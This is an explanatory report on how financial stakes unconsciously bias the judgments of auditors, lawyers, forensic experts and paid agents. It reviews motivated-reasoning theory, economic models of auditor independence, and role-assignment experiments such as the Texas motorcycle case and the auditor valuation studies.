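# Unconscious bias from financial stakes in auditors, physicians and paid advisers

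## What financial bias in professional judgment is and how it is tested

Many professionals owe an impartial judgment to one party while another party pays them, or earn more if the judgment goes a certain way. An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of investors, but the company pays the fee. A physician chooses drugs for patients and eats lunches from the drugs' makers. Researchers in psychology, economics and medicine have studied whether such money changes professionals' conclusions, by how much, and whether the professionals notice.

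Suppose an auditor is checking the accounts of a software company that signed a three-year contract in December and counted most of the income in the current year. The accounting rules favour spreading the income over the three years but leave some room for judgment. The finance director explains why this contract is special, and the auditor finds a clause that fits the explanation and approves the accounts. Nobody offered a bribe, and the auditor sincerely believes the treatment is acceptable. But the same auditor might have objected if working for a bank that was about to lend to the company.

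Choices of this kind are routine. SF Magazine's *What Do People Actually Do?* gives the examples of whether an item is an expense or a capital investment, when to recognise revenue, and how much to set aside for customers who will not pay. James Martin's summary of a 2002 article on auditors cites a survey in which 67% of audit partners reported negotiating with at least half of their clients over how to account for various items.

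### The terms

A conflict of interest is a situation in which someone who owes another person an impartial judgment gains if the judgment goes one way. *Conflict of Interest* (2009), a National Academies report on medicine, defines it as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. *Conflict of interest*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, adds that the conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest influences anyone.

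Motivated reasoning is searching for and weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. Unconscious financial bias is a shift in what a person sincerely believes, caused by a financial stake whose effect the person underestimates or does not notice. Deliberate shading is reporting, for financial gain, a judgment one does not hold.

In this report, "unconscious bias" means the effect of a financial stake on a professional's judgment without the professional's awareness, not prejudice against social groups, which is the usual meaning in everyday English. Chugh, Bazerman and Banaji connect the two in *Bounded Ethicality as a Psychological Barrier to Recognizing Conflicts of Interest*, where they draw on research into implicit stereotypes to argue that people cannot observe much of their own thinking. Researchers who study financial bias mostly compare finished judgments, such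 as valuations or prescriptions, between people with different stakes, while those who study stereotypes often time reactions in milliseconds to detect an association with a group.

### Sincere bias and moral seduction

If auditors side with their clients more often than disinterested reviewers would, the money may have changed what the auditors believe. But the auditors may also know the accounts are wrong and approve them anyway, or the clients may have hired auditors who would have agreed with them without being paid.

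The argument that financial stakes change what professionals believe starts from a general account of how wishes affect thought. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Kunda argues that people with a directional goal try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and reach the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. They recall the memories and rules that help, without realising that a different wish would have led them to recall different ones. Kunda calls the result an "illusion of objectivity". It follows that an auditor can find honest-seeming reasons to give a client good news when a rule is ambiguous, but has to give bad news when the rule is plain.

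In *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, Moore and Loewenstein (2004) suggest why a professional's training might not correct for this. They propose that self-interest usually works quickly, without effort and out of reach of introspection, while professional duty takes deliberate thought. They do not claim that this holds for every conflict or every person. People have less capacity for deliberate thought when they are busy or tired. Chugh and colleagues add that people see themselves as moral, competent and deserving, qualities that would make someone immune, so they do not look for conflicts in their own case. They cite a series of studies in which about 85% of participants rated themselves more objective than their average peer.

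In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock and colleagues combined these ideas into what they call moral seduction theory. It is the fullest statement of the sincere-bias explanation.

1. The structure of the job creates a stake. Managers hire and fire the auditor, audit firms sell other services to the same client, and individual auditors often go on to work for clients.
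2. The stake colours perception. Auditors give more weight to evidence that supports the client's figures and examine contrary evidence more harshly.
3. The form of the task makes assent easy. People are more willing to endorse someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, and an auditor only has to say whether the client's figures comply with the rules.
4. Small concessions grow. In one year the auditor lets pass a practice at the edge of what the rules permit. The next year the client goes slightly past the edge, and an objection would call the earlier approval into question. In the third year the auditor endorses a clear violation, hoping that the client will fix it. By the fourth, auditor and client are hiding what they did.
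5. The people to whom the auditor answers every day, clients and superiors, have known preferences. Having to justify oneself to them produces better arguments for going along.
6. Throughout, auditors keep their good opinion of themselves. A representative of the American accountants' institute told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, in 2000: "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being."

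Moore and colleagues offer the year-by-year sequence as a hypothesis about how an honest firm could end up in a fraud. Its last stage is plainly deliberate. The theory predicts that many corrupt auditors were at first only biased, and that sudden leaps into wrongdoing are rare. Moore and colleagues base their further claim that intentional corruption is "probably the exception" on psychological research into judgment in general, not on a count of failed audits.

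That research has gaps. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) find the best support for bias in how people evaluate evidence they already have. Support for biased memory is weaker, with small and uneven effects. Many of the studies they review concern politics and identity, and it remains open whether a goal unrelated to a person's self-image can cause motivated reasoning. This matters a good deal for financial bias, although a professional's income and self-image are usually closely connected.

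### Deliberate shading as a calculation

Economists have usually modelled the auditor as someone who sees the problem and then decides what to do about it. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) clearly explains the best-known version, which Linda DeAngelo published in 1981. The first year's audit costs more than later ones because the auditor has to learn the client's business. Firms competing for the client bid below cost in that first year ("low-balling") and expect to recover the loss through later fees. The auditor loses those later earnings above avoidable cost, called quasi-rents, if the client leaves, and this gives the client leverage over the auditor.

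Against this stands everything else the auditor could lose. If the auditor approves false accounts and the truth comes out, other clients may leave too. DeAngelo called the quasi-rents from those clients a "collateral bond" against cheating. Adding legal liability, one can write the decision in simplified form. Let *r* be the value of keeping the client, *R* the quasi-rents from other clients, *L* the expected damages after exposure, and *p* the probability of exposure. Approving the false accounts pays when

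*r* > *p*(*R* + *L*).

If a client is worth $2 million and exposure would cost a large audit firm $100 million (both figures are invented), cheating pays only if the chance of exposure is below 2%. For a small firm with $10 million to lose, cheating pays if the chance is below 20%. DeAngelo therefore predicts that larger audit firms will be more independent, and Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, stresses spreading fee income over many clients for the same reason.

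This explanation is appealing because it needs no hidden psychology and makes testable predictions about fees, firm size and liability. It also fits some cases. During the stock market boom of the late 1990s, some analysts told investors to buy shares they were selling themselves, and Moore and Loewenstein describe the analysts' e-mails to colleagues as shockingly cynical.

The model has its own weak points. DeAngelo's argument depends on auditing having a significant learning curve, but Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown this empirically. Moore and colleagues describe the research on firm size as inconclusive, and note that a firm with thousands of clients may have little to fear from losing one, while the career of the partner in charge of that client may depend on keeping it. The *r* and the *R* then belong to different people. A 1995 US law also reduced accounting firms'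 liability in securities fraud cases, which lowered *L*.

A more basic difficulty is that the model assumes the auditor has already discovered the breach. DeAngelo defined audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounts and reports it, but the calculation above covers only reporting. An auditor who reads the evidence from the client's point of view may never discover the breach, and so never have to decide whether to report it.

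### Selection

Payers choose whom to pay. A company that wants a clean audit opinion has good reason to look for an auditor likely to give one, and Moore and colleagues cite research showing that clients are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. A drug company looking for paid speakers will naturally approach physicians who already like the drug. People also choose jobs that fit their views, so someone who thinks a product is excellent is more likely to take a job selling it.

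If selection is the full explanation, the payment changes no one's mind. Payment and favourable judgment go together because the same opinion produced both. Selection is in some ways the simplest of the three explanations, since it requires neither self-deception nor lying, and it could in principle account for any simple correlation between money and opinion. Investors who rely on sincere optimists chosen by the company would still get a slanted picture. Taking the choice of auditor away from the company could do a lot to correct this, but warning the optimists about their bias would do nothing.

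### Enron and the choice of remedy

These distinctions became a practical matter after the energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms, and Andersen's leaders had overruled their own internal standards group on the Enron account. The restatement that set off the collapse cut Enron's reported profits by $650 million, and WorldCom, another Andersen client, later cut its own by $9 billion. A court convicted Andersen of obstructing justice and the firm shut down, though the Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 2005. By 1999, according to a review panel that Moore and colleagues cite, services other than auditing brought in 66% of the major accounting firms' revenues.

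Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which among other things increased the penalties for fraud and made chief executives answerable for their companies' accounts. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* that the real problem was unconscious bias, not fraud. Penalties raise *L* in the inequality, so they should deter someone who is weighing whether to commit fraud, but they do much less to change the judgment of someone who is unaware of being biased.

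The dispute was hard to settle from documents. At hearings in 2000, the SEC's commissioners looked for an e-mail or memo showing an auditor knowingly giving way, and the industry replied that there was no evidence of a single tainted audit. Moore and colleagues answer that a sincerely biased auditor would never write such a memo. That is a fair point, but a missing memo is not evidence of sincere bias either, so the question needed a different kind of test.

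### Four tests

Role-assignment experiments rule out selection by putting people on one side of a dispute at random, giving both sides the same facts and comparing their judgments. The two groups should hold the same opinions beforehand, on average, so a gap between their judgments must come from the assignment. Balancing earlier beliefs also helps with a problem that Hutmacher and colleagues regard as central to the field. People usually already believe what they want to be true, so a judgment that looks biased may reflect only those earlier beliefs.

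This test cannot distinguish sincere belief from deliberate shading, since both produce the gap. Researchers also need an independent benchmark to tell which side is wrong. Besides money, a role brings loyalty, a person to please and a one-sided set of arguments to think about. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that the side people worked for shifted their judgments, while the way they earned their fee made no detectable difference.

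Researchers use accuracy incentives to test whether a biased judgment is sincere. After a person has given a public judgment, the researcher asks for a private one and pays more the closer it is to the truth or to a neutral panel's answer. Someone who knowingly shaded the public judgment should now answer honestly to earn the money. If the private judgment still favours the original payer, the person probably believes it. Researchers can then ask people how much they think their role swayed them and compare the answer with the actual bias, to see whether they failed to notice it or underestimated it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found that people mostly underestimated it.

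Paying people for accuracy has limits as a test of bias. A few dollars may not outweigh the wish to look consistent. Kunda reviews experiments in which a demand for accuracy reduced errors when people heard of it before they saw the information, but had no effect when it came afterwards. A late incentive can therefore show that a person sincerely holds a belief, but not that the bias was unavoidable. Kunda also notes that wanting to be accurate helps only people who have a better way of reasoning available. A bias that persists despite payment may therefore have causes other than self-interest, unless the researcher has also randomly assigned the financial stake.

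The own-money test, which can be used outside the laboratory, checks whether professionals choose for themselves what they recommend to clients. An adviser who buys the same expensive fund for a personal pension presumably believes in it, and the analysts who sold what they told others to buy presumably did not. The test is little help in finding the source of a sincere belief, which might be the commission, poor training or selection into the job. Advisers may also differ from their clients in wealth, age or appetite for risk, so a mismatch is not necessarily a sign of dishonesty. Nor does a match prove sincerity, because an analyst who owns a share gains when clients bid up its price. The test cannot be used in some professions, such as auditing, because an auditor has no personal set of accounts to approve.

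Within-person comparison uses records of real payments. Researchers follow the same physician, for example, before and after a first payment from a drug company to see whether prescribing changes. Fixed traits, such as training or a long-standing liking for the company's products, cannot explain a change, which removes the simplest form of selection bias. The timing of payments can still bias the result. If sales representatives approach physicians whose interest in a drug is already rising, prescriptions will go up after the payment even if it had no effect. Researchers can look for this by checking whether prescribing was already climbing, or by comparing the physician with similar colleagues who received nothing over the same months. Even a clean result shows only that behaviour changed, not why. Prescribing would look the same in the records whether the physician learned something useful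 over a sponsored lunch, was swayed by it without noticing, or was knowingly returning a favour.

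## People randomly assigned to a side: the Texas motorcycle lawsuit and hired forensic experts

Much of the evidence from role-assignment experiments is based on one lawsuit. A car ran into the back of a motorcycle at an intersection in Texas, and the motorcyclist sued the driver for $100,000. In the early 1990s three economists and a law professor condensed the court papers into a 27-page file and began giving it to students, assigning half to the motorcyclist's side and half to the driver's.

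### The motorcycle case

The researchers wanted an ambiguous case. Nobody saw the collision, and the physical evidence doesn't show how it happened. The driver admitted to drinking earlier in the day, but the evidence conflicts on whether he was impaired. The motorcyclist may have entered the intersection carelessly, and under Texas law he would get nothing if his negligence exceeded the driver's. His claim for pain and suffering looks high compared with the medical evidence. Stark and Milyavsky (2019) reused the file in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* and described it as legally simple but factually ambiguous.

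Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1993), in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, gave the case file to 80 undergraduates and 80 law students and randomly assigned each to be plaintiff or defendant. They told everyone that a retired Texas judge had already decided the case. Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award and named a settlement they thought a neutral third party would consider fair. On average, plaintiffs guessed $14,527 more than defendants, a gap nearly half the size of the actual $30,560 award, and their fair settlement was $17,709 higher. Students also recalled more arguments for their own side and thought a judge would find their side's arguments stronger.

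The judge was part of the experiment's set-up. According to Stark and Milyavsky, an expert in civil litigation had read the case file and put a value on it. The researchers were interested only in the gap between the two sides' estimates, so any figure would have worked. The gap therefore shows that one or both sides misjudged the case, but not which.

The researchers paid students for accurate guesses. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a set of lecture notes (Autor, 2006), describes the terms of a 1995 version. A student earned an extra $1 for a guess within $5,000 of the award. The defendant started the negotiation with $10, and each $10,000 in the case was worth $1, so a settlement of $40,000 moved $4 to the plaintiff. A plaintiff who expected $25,000 had no obvious reason to write down $45,000 and lose the bonus. The gap is therefore some evidence that the students believed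 their guesses, though $1 is a weak incentive to be accurate.

The gap also affected the negotiation. Each pair had 30 minutes, divided into six rounds of sealed offers. If the offers overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. Otherwise, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees, up to $25,000 each, and they tried again. If they hadn't settled by the end of the sixth round, the judge's award applied.

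Suppose that both sides care only about money. Let *P* be the award the plaintiff expects, *D* the award the defendant expects, and *c* the legal fees that each can still avoid by settling now. The plaintiff should accept anything above *P* − *c*, and the defendant should pay anything below *D* + *c*. They can make a deal only if

*P* − *D* ≤ 2*c*.

In the first round *c* is $25,000, so a deal is possible if the plaintiff expects at most $50,000 more than the defendant. Each failed round lowers *c* by $5,000. With a gap of $41,800, the two sides have a little room for agreement in the first round and none after that.

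The $41,800 figure comes from a later experiment with the same file, reported in *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997). It is the average gap among the ten pairs that never settled. The average among the 39 pairs that did settle was $6,562. In the 1993 experiment, pairs with wider gaps also tended to negotiate longer and fail to settle more often. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) had reported consistent results from two earlier bargaining experiments, in which a failure to agree started a costly strike. It found that negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome favoured themselves.

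### Learning one's role before or after reading

A link between wide gaps in the two sides' guesses and failed negotiations does not prove that the gaps caused the failures. Competitive people, for example, might make extreme guesses and also refuse to compromise. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) addressed this by varying when people learned their roles. One group learned their roles before reading the file, making their guesses and negotiating. The other group read the file and made their guesses before learning their roles, just before negotiating.

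Both groups bargained with the same roles, case file and money at stake, but one group learned their side before reading the file and making their guesses, and the other learned it afterward. The students who learned it afterward settled more often. If plaintiffs had held out simply because they wanted more money, it should have made no difference when they learned their side, since everyone wanted more money by the time they bargained.

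Babcock and colleagues also say that students who learned their role late showed no self-serving bias. This adds little, because those students made their guesses without knowing which answer would suit them. Their higher rate of settlement is more informative. Autor adds that when students learned their role no longer seems to matter once the analysis accounts for differences in what the two sides expected, which is what we would see if biased expectations were preventing settlements.

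The researchers' explanation is that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate they have already made. But the late group both read the file before learning their side and wrote down an estimate before they had any reason to prefer a different one. Either could have reduced their bias, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The result is similar to Kunda's point about the timing of demands for accuracy.

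Babcock and colleagues point out that real litigants cannot use this remedy, because a driver knows from the moment of the crash who hit whom. But a hired expert could in principle read a file before learning who is paying.

### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

Babcock and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy for people who already know their side. They recruited 98 MBA students at the University of Chicago and the University of Pennsylvania, whose grades in a negotiation class depended partly on the outcome of the negotiation. After the students read the file, the researchers gave half of the pairs a note. In it, they told the students that disputants often overlook weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the judge, and asked them to write down the weaknesses in their own case.

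| | No note (26 pairs) | Listed weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between plaintiff's and defendant's guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal fees | $27,308 | $13,478 |

These are large differences, but the failure rates are based on only nine pairs that failed to settle in one group and one in the other. Besides asking for a list, the note told plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect and defendants that awards are often higher, so some students may just have moved their guesses in the direction indicated. But the same researchers had earlier told disputants about the bias without asking for a list, and neither the bias nor the settlement rate changed. Those disputants expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

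Stark and Milyavsky repeated the exercise with 468 students from twelve American law schools, who played the parties' lawyers instead of the parties. They removed a sentence they thought too suggestive from the original note and raised all the sums in the case by half to allow for inflation. They also changed one of the two questions, which had originally asked what settlement a neutral person would consider fair, to ask what the students themselves would consider fair, regardless of what the judge had awarded.

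Without the note, students on the plaintiff's side guessed an award $8,172 higher than those on the defendant's side, a difference that was only marginally significant. Their idea of a fair settlement was $16,351 higher. Listing the weaknesses in their client's case removed the gap in guesses but left the gap in fair settlements almost unchanged, at $15,684, even among students who described the weaknesses sensibly.

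The students could win a prize for guessing the award correctly, but nobody can check an opinion about fairness in the same way. Babcock and colleagues cite a simple example of such opinions from 1979, when Messick and Sentis told people that someone who worked seven hours had earned $25 and asked what someone who worked ten hours should get. People who had worked the ten hours said $35.24 on average, and people who had worked the seven said $30.29. Many professional questions, such as whether an accounting treatment is acceptable, involve both a prediction of how a regulator would rule and an opinion about what is reasonable. If the law students are a guide, thinking about the weaknesses in a client's position will help more with the prediction than with the opinion.

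It is doubtful that this helps working lawyers. In a 2010 study described by Stark and Milyavsky, Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues tried to reduce practising lawyers' overconfidence about their own pending cases but could not reproduce the classroom result. They suggested that deeper investment in real cases makes people harder to correct.

### Replications

In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) used a computer laboratory to repeat the 1995 experiment on role timing. Participants who knew their role before reading again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller than in the original. A Bayesian analysis of the combined evidence found that no effect was more likely than an effect. Hippel and Hoeppner attribute this to the effect being small in a tightly controlled laboratory and call the replication a success, which seems generous. In their mediation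 analysis, the way participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole influence of role knowledge on settlement. This fits the biased-reading explanation, but a mediation analysis of such a small and uncertain effect is weak evidence.

Stark and Milyavsky's results also suggest that the early experiments overstated the bias in predictions. The two researchers compare the experiments using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. For predictions of the award, *d* was 0.42 in the 1993 experiment, 0.76 among the MBA students who received no note, and 0.24 among the law students. If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.24 means that about 59% of people on the plaintiff's side guess higher than the average person on the defendant's side, compared with 50% if there were no bias. For judgments of fairness, the figures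 are much closer: 0.53 in 1993 and 0.49 among the law students.

Several changes could explain the smaller bias in predictions. The law students worked online and unsupervised, represented someone else, and had brief instructions on the relevant law. They also competed for ten gift cards worth $50 or $100, an average of at most about $2 for each of the 468 students, compared with the $1 incentive.

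Students who scored high on a questionnaire measuring dislike of ambiguity and desire for definite answers showed more bias. Only the 14% with the highest scores showed a statistically significant bias in predicting the award, but nearly everyone except the lowest scorers showed one in judging fairness.

### Students, small stakes and real disputes

Higher pay does not seem to change the result much, which matters because students negotiating over a few dollars or a class grade have little reason to think hard. Engel and Glöckner (2012), cited by Stark and Milyavsky, made students prosecutors or defence lawyers in a simulated criminal case and offered €100 for an accurate prediction of the court's ruling. The students' predictions still favoured their own side. This is better evidence of sincere belief than the motorcycle case, where the bonus was $1.

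Participants might also have acted biased because they thought a litigant should. Babcock and colleagues reply that biased participants lost money or grade points when they failed to settle. This is probably right for the negotiations but less convincing for the fairness question, where participants lost nothing by playing the role.

Real disputes have real stakes, but researchers cannot assign the sides at random. A study of about 2,000 California civil trials, which Stark and Milyavsky also cite, compared each verdict with the last offers the two sides had turned down. Plaintiffs had rejected an offer better than the verdict in 61% of cases and defendants in 24%, but the defendants' mistakes cost them an average of $1.14 million, against $43,100 for plaintiffs. Lawyers with more years of experience did no better. The errors are consistent with biased predictions, but a lawyer can also make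 a reasonable forecast and lose. The sample also contains only disputes that failed to settle, where bad predictions are likely to be more common than usual.

The field evidence that most closely matches the laboratory results comes from teachers' pay negotiations in Pennsylvania, where both sides cite pay in comparable districts. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996) asked union and school board representatives which districts they considered comparable. Unions tended to list districts with higher salaries than school boards did, and strikes were more common where the two lists differed more. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) present this as the same fairness bias found in the laboratory, with an effect on strikes.

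These were experienced negotiators with a great deal to lose, so the objection that the subjects were only students doesn't apply. But they weren't randomly assigned to a side, which was much of what made the motorcycle case persuasive. Autor points out that their answers may have been strategic, since a negotiator might give researchers the same list used at the bargaining table. A third factor, such as a history of bad relations in a district, could also cause both different lists and more strikes. And union officials may have chosen the job because they already thought teachers were underpaid. The survey makes it more plausible that the bias found in the laboratory exists outside it, but doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from being on a side.

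### Forensic experts hired by the prosecution or the defence

One experiment used working professionals, a realistic task and random assignment. In American courts, psychologists and psychiatrists often testify about how likely an offender is to commit more crimes, and each side hires its own experts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013), a commentary on a law blog, distinguishes three possible reasons why these experts disagree in favour of the sides that hired them. An expert may be a hired gun, may unconsciously favour the side that hired them, or may have unusual views that led the lawyers to choose them. In this report's terms, these are deliberate shading, unconscious bias and selection.

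Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, ruled out the third possibility. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review offender files, and deceived each into believing they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. (The Association for Psychological Science's press release, *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, gives the number of experts who received files as 118.) Every expert scored the same four files, which came from real past cases.

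The experts used two standard instruments. With the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, the evaluator rates 20 traits and behaviours, including lack of remorse and shallow emotion. The Static-99R, designed for sexual offenders, relies mostly on recorded facts such as age and previous convictions. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to assign higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest effect size was a *d* of 0.85. At that size, about 80% of the prosecution's experts would score an offender above the average for the defence's experts.

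The effects were larger on the Psychopathy Checklist. An evaluator who reads that an offender apologised in court has to decide whether the remorse was real, and a wish to help one side can influence that decision without the evaluator feeling dishonest. Counting convictions requires far less judgment. This fits Kunda's view that people reach the conclusions they want only to the extent that they can justify them, and later experiments on advisers have tested the role of ambiguity more directly. But two instruments are a small sample, and they differ in length and subject as well as in how much judgment they require.

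The experiment cannot fully separate unconscious bias from deliberate shading. Murrie and colleagues did not pay experts for matching a neutral panel, so some may have knowingly helped their side. The Volokh Conspiracy allows for this but attributes most of the effect to unconscious bias. The experts' own statements support that reading. Murrie and Boccaccini sent participants their scores afterwards, and according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts still did not see themselves as biased. Randy Otto, a forensic psychologist at the University of South Florida, described the usual attitude in his field as "it's a problem, but it's not a problem for me".

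The experts' confidence is a little more reasonable than it sounds. The bias shows up in the difference between the two groups, and an expert who has scored cases for only one side can't tell whether they would have scored them differently for the other. Someone who gave a high score can always point to something in the file that justifies it. But this also makes an expert's assurance of objectivity nearly worthless as evidence, since biased and unbiased experts would give the same assurance for the same reasons.

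### Debaters and the effect of taking a side

In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele tested whether being assigned a side to defend changes people's own beliefs. They studied international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign experienced debaters to one side of a motion. The researchers asked debaters about facts relevant to the motion and paid them for accurate answers. Debaters' factual beliefs shifted towards the side they had to defend, and they became more confident in the strength of that side's position. The shifts were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after debaters heard an hour of opposing arguments, and also when the payment for accuracy was ten times as large.

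Stark and Milyavsky report that Eigen and Listokin found a similar result among first-year law students in a moot court competition. The students argued closely balanced appeals for sides they had not chosen, and on average those on each side believed the merits favoured their own.

No one in either competition earned more if their side was in fact right. A weakness of this whole line of research as evidence about financial bias is that taking a side may itself cause the bias usually attributed to money. The forensic experts were paid to review files, not to give particular scores. Stark and Milyavsky's law students represented a client and had no share in the damages, yet their bias about fairness was about as large as that of the students who had played the parties themselves in 1993. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman likewise found that the way people earned their fee made no detectable difference.

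Money therefore seems to matter in these experiments mainly because it decides whom a person works for. A lawyer on a flat fee can be as partisan as one who takes a third of the damages, and removing the bonus from an expert's contract may do little if the expert still works for one party. The results are much weaker evidence about financial stakes that don't put a person on anyone's side, such as a commission that a client never sees or shares in a company whose product the owner has to assess. The participants also knew they were on one side of a dispute, often with an opponent arguing the other, whereas auditors have a duty to be impartial. Experiments in which people value a company for its buyer or its seller come closer to testing whether such a duty protects against bias.

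## Auditors judging the accounts of the firm that hired them

An audit opinion is an outside accounting firm's formal judgment of whether a company's financial statements fairly present its condition. Most companies get a clean opinion, but an auditor who has a reservation records it in a modified opinion. One of the most severe modified opinions is the going-concern opinion, which warns investors and lenders that the company may not survive the coming year.

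In the United States, a committee of the board of directors formally appoints a listed company's auditor, but the auditor deals mostly with the managers who prepared the figures.

### Room for judgment in the rules

American auditors check accounts against generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), which often require the company to make estimates. In 2010 Moore and colleagues published three experiments on conflicts of interest, and one of the cases they wrote for auditors shows how much an estimate can matter. A sporting-goods chain sells $1.28 million of memberships evenly over a year, made up of $200,000 of one-year plans, $240,000 of three-year plans and $840,000 of lifetime plans. If the chain spreads each fee over the life of the membership, it has earned half of the one-year fees and a sixth of the three-year fees by the end of the year, or $140,000. The lifetime fees are harder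 to spread, because nobody knows how long those members will keep shopping there. They add $84,000 to the year's income if spread over five years, but only $21,000 if spread over twenty. The chain in the case counted the whole $1.28 million as income at once.

Auditors usually decide only whether the company's figure complies with GAAP. Shafer, Ketchand and Morris argue in *Auditors' willingness to advocate client-preferred accounting principles* that auditors should also judge whether the accounting method is the most appropriate, and that many now advocate whatever method the client prefers.

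Specialists disagree even when they have no client to please, so one lenient audit is weak evidence of bias. Martin mentions an annual magazine survey in which 30 to 50 tax professionals worked on the same hypothetical return, and their answers always varied widely.

### The same accounts for the company or for an investor

Moore and colleagues ran an experiment with 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms. The auditors had five years' experience on average. Each read five cases. Half read that they were the company's external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor who was considering investing in the company. All of them said whether they accepted the company's accounting and what they thought the right figures were. Nine auditors later withdrew their answers.

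Auditors working for the company accepted its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor (Cohen's *d* of about 0.37). If the role had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time (*p* = 0.037). More experienced auditors did no better or worse.

The auditors' own figures also favoured whoever they worked for, but the evidence is weaker. Moore and colleagues report an *F* statistic of 4.07 (*F* compares the difference between groups with the variation within them) and a *p*-value of 0.081. These don't match, because with this many participants an *F* of 4.07 gives a *p*-value of about 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 limit for statistical significance. The printed averages and spreads fit the higher *p*-value better, so the *F* is probably the misprint. Moore and colleagues treat the result as non-significant, which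 seems right.

They also varied whether auditors saw the company's accounting before or after working out their own figures. According to moral seduction theory, people agree to a biased proposal more easily than they make one, but the order made no detectable difference here.

All the auditors had recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its conviction, and several worried that its fate would reflect badly on them. The consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Moore and colleagues think the resulting suspicion, together with cases written to push the limits of GAAP, explains why the auditors rejected the accounting nearly three-quarters of the time. They find it striking that the role still affected the auditors' judgments. That's reasonable, since people who know a study is about bias will probably try not to show any. But the cases were hypothetical and nobody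 had to defend an answer to a client, so the eight-point difference is weak evidence of how large the bias is in ordinary audits.

The comparison between the two roles could understate or overstate the effect of bias. Four of the five cases in the investor version described the company as a regular client of KPMG, one of the Big Four. The paper doesn't name the participants' employer, but if it was KPMG, the investor group also had a reason to judge the company leniently, and the experiment understates the effect. It could also overstate the effect, because an external auditor may reasonably ask whether a method is acceptable, while an adviser to a cautious investor asks whether it is the best one. Some of the eight points could come from that difference in the job rather than from bias.

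### Private valuations and admitted bias

The auditors earned nothing for accuracy, so we can't tell from their answers whether they believed what they said. For the second and third experiments, Moore and colleagues recruited members of the public and students, 112 people per experiment, and added an incentive for accuracy. Each group of four had a buyer and a seller of E-Settle, a company that resolved disputes online, and an agent for each. All four read the same background report. The buyer and seller each valued the company, and their agents publicly endorsed the figure or suggested changes.

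The agents then wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and were told to be as impartial as they could. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and agents who came within $3 million of that figure earned an extra $3. The agents also estimated how much their role had changed their valuation.

| | Average private valuation | Distance from the experts' $14 million | Bias the agents admitted |
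|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, sellers' agents | $17.6 million | +$3.6 million | +$0.89 million |
| Second experiment, buyers' agents | $9.8 million | −$4.2 million | −$0.13 million |
| Third experiment, sellers' agents | $16.5 million | +$2.5 million | +$1.14 million |
| Third experiment, buyers' agents | $11.3 million | −$2.7 million | −$0.61 million |

(The distances come from subtracting the printed averages. For the first row, the paper's text gives $2.9 million instead of $3.6 million.)

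The two sides erred by similar amounts in opposite directions, as we would expect if their roles caused the errors. In the second experiment, the agents rated their own bias at 4.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. But when they estimated it in dollars, the two sides together acknowledged only about $1.0 million of the $7.8 million gap between them. In the third experiment, they acknowledged about $1.8 million of a $5.2 million gap. The answer scale stopped at $3 million in either direction, which may have lowered a few estimates, but the averages are too low for this to explain much.

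Agents could also bet on being within $1.5 million of the experts. In the third experiment, 57% took the bet, but only 25% of valuations were that close. The gap between the two sides persisted despite the accuracy incentive, so the bias was probably at least largely sincere.

The gap between the buyers' and sellers' agents may have had causes other than a wish to help the client. Each agent had just read the buyer's or seller's own valuation, and people's estimates tend to move towards a number they have recently seen, which is called anchoring. The gap remained when Moore and colleagues controlled for the earlier figure, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation. Agents may also have wanted to be consistent with their public reports. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that working professionals would feel the same pressure even more strongly. Their reply fits auditors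 well, because auditors start from the client's numbers and sign a public opinion.

### The form of pay made no detectable difference

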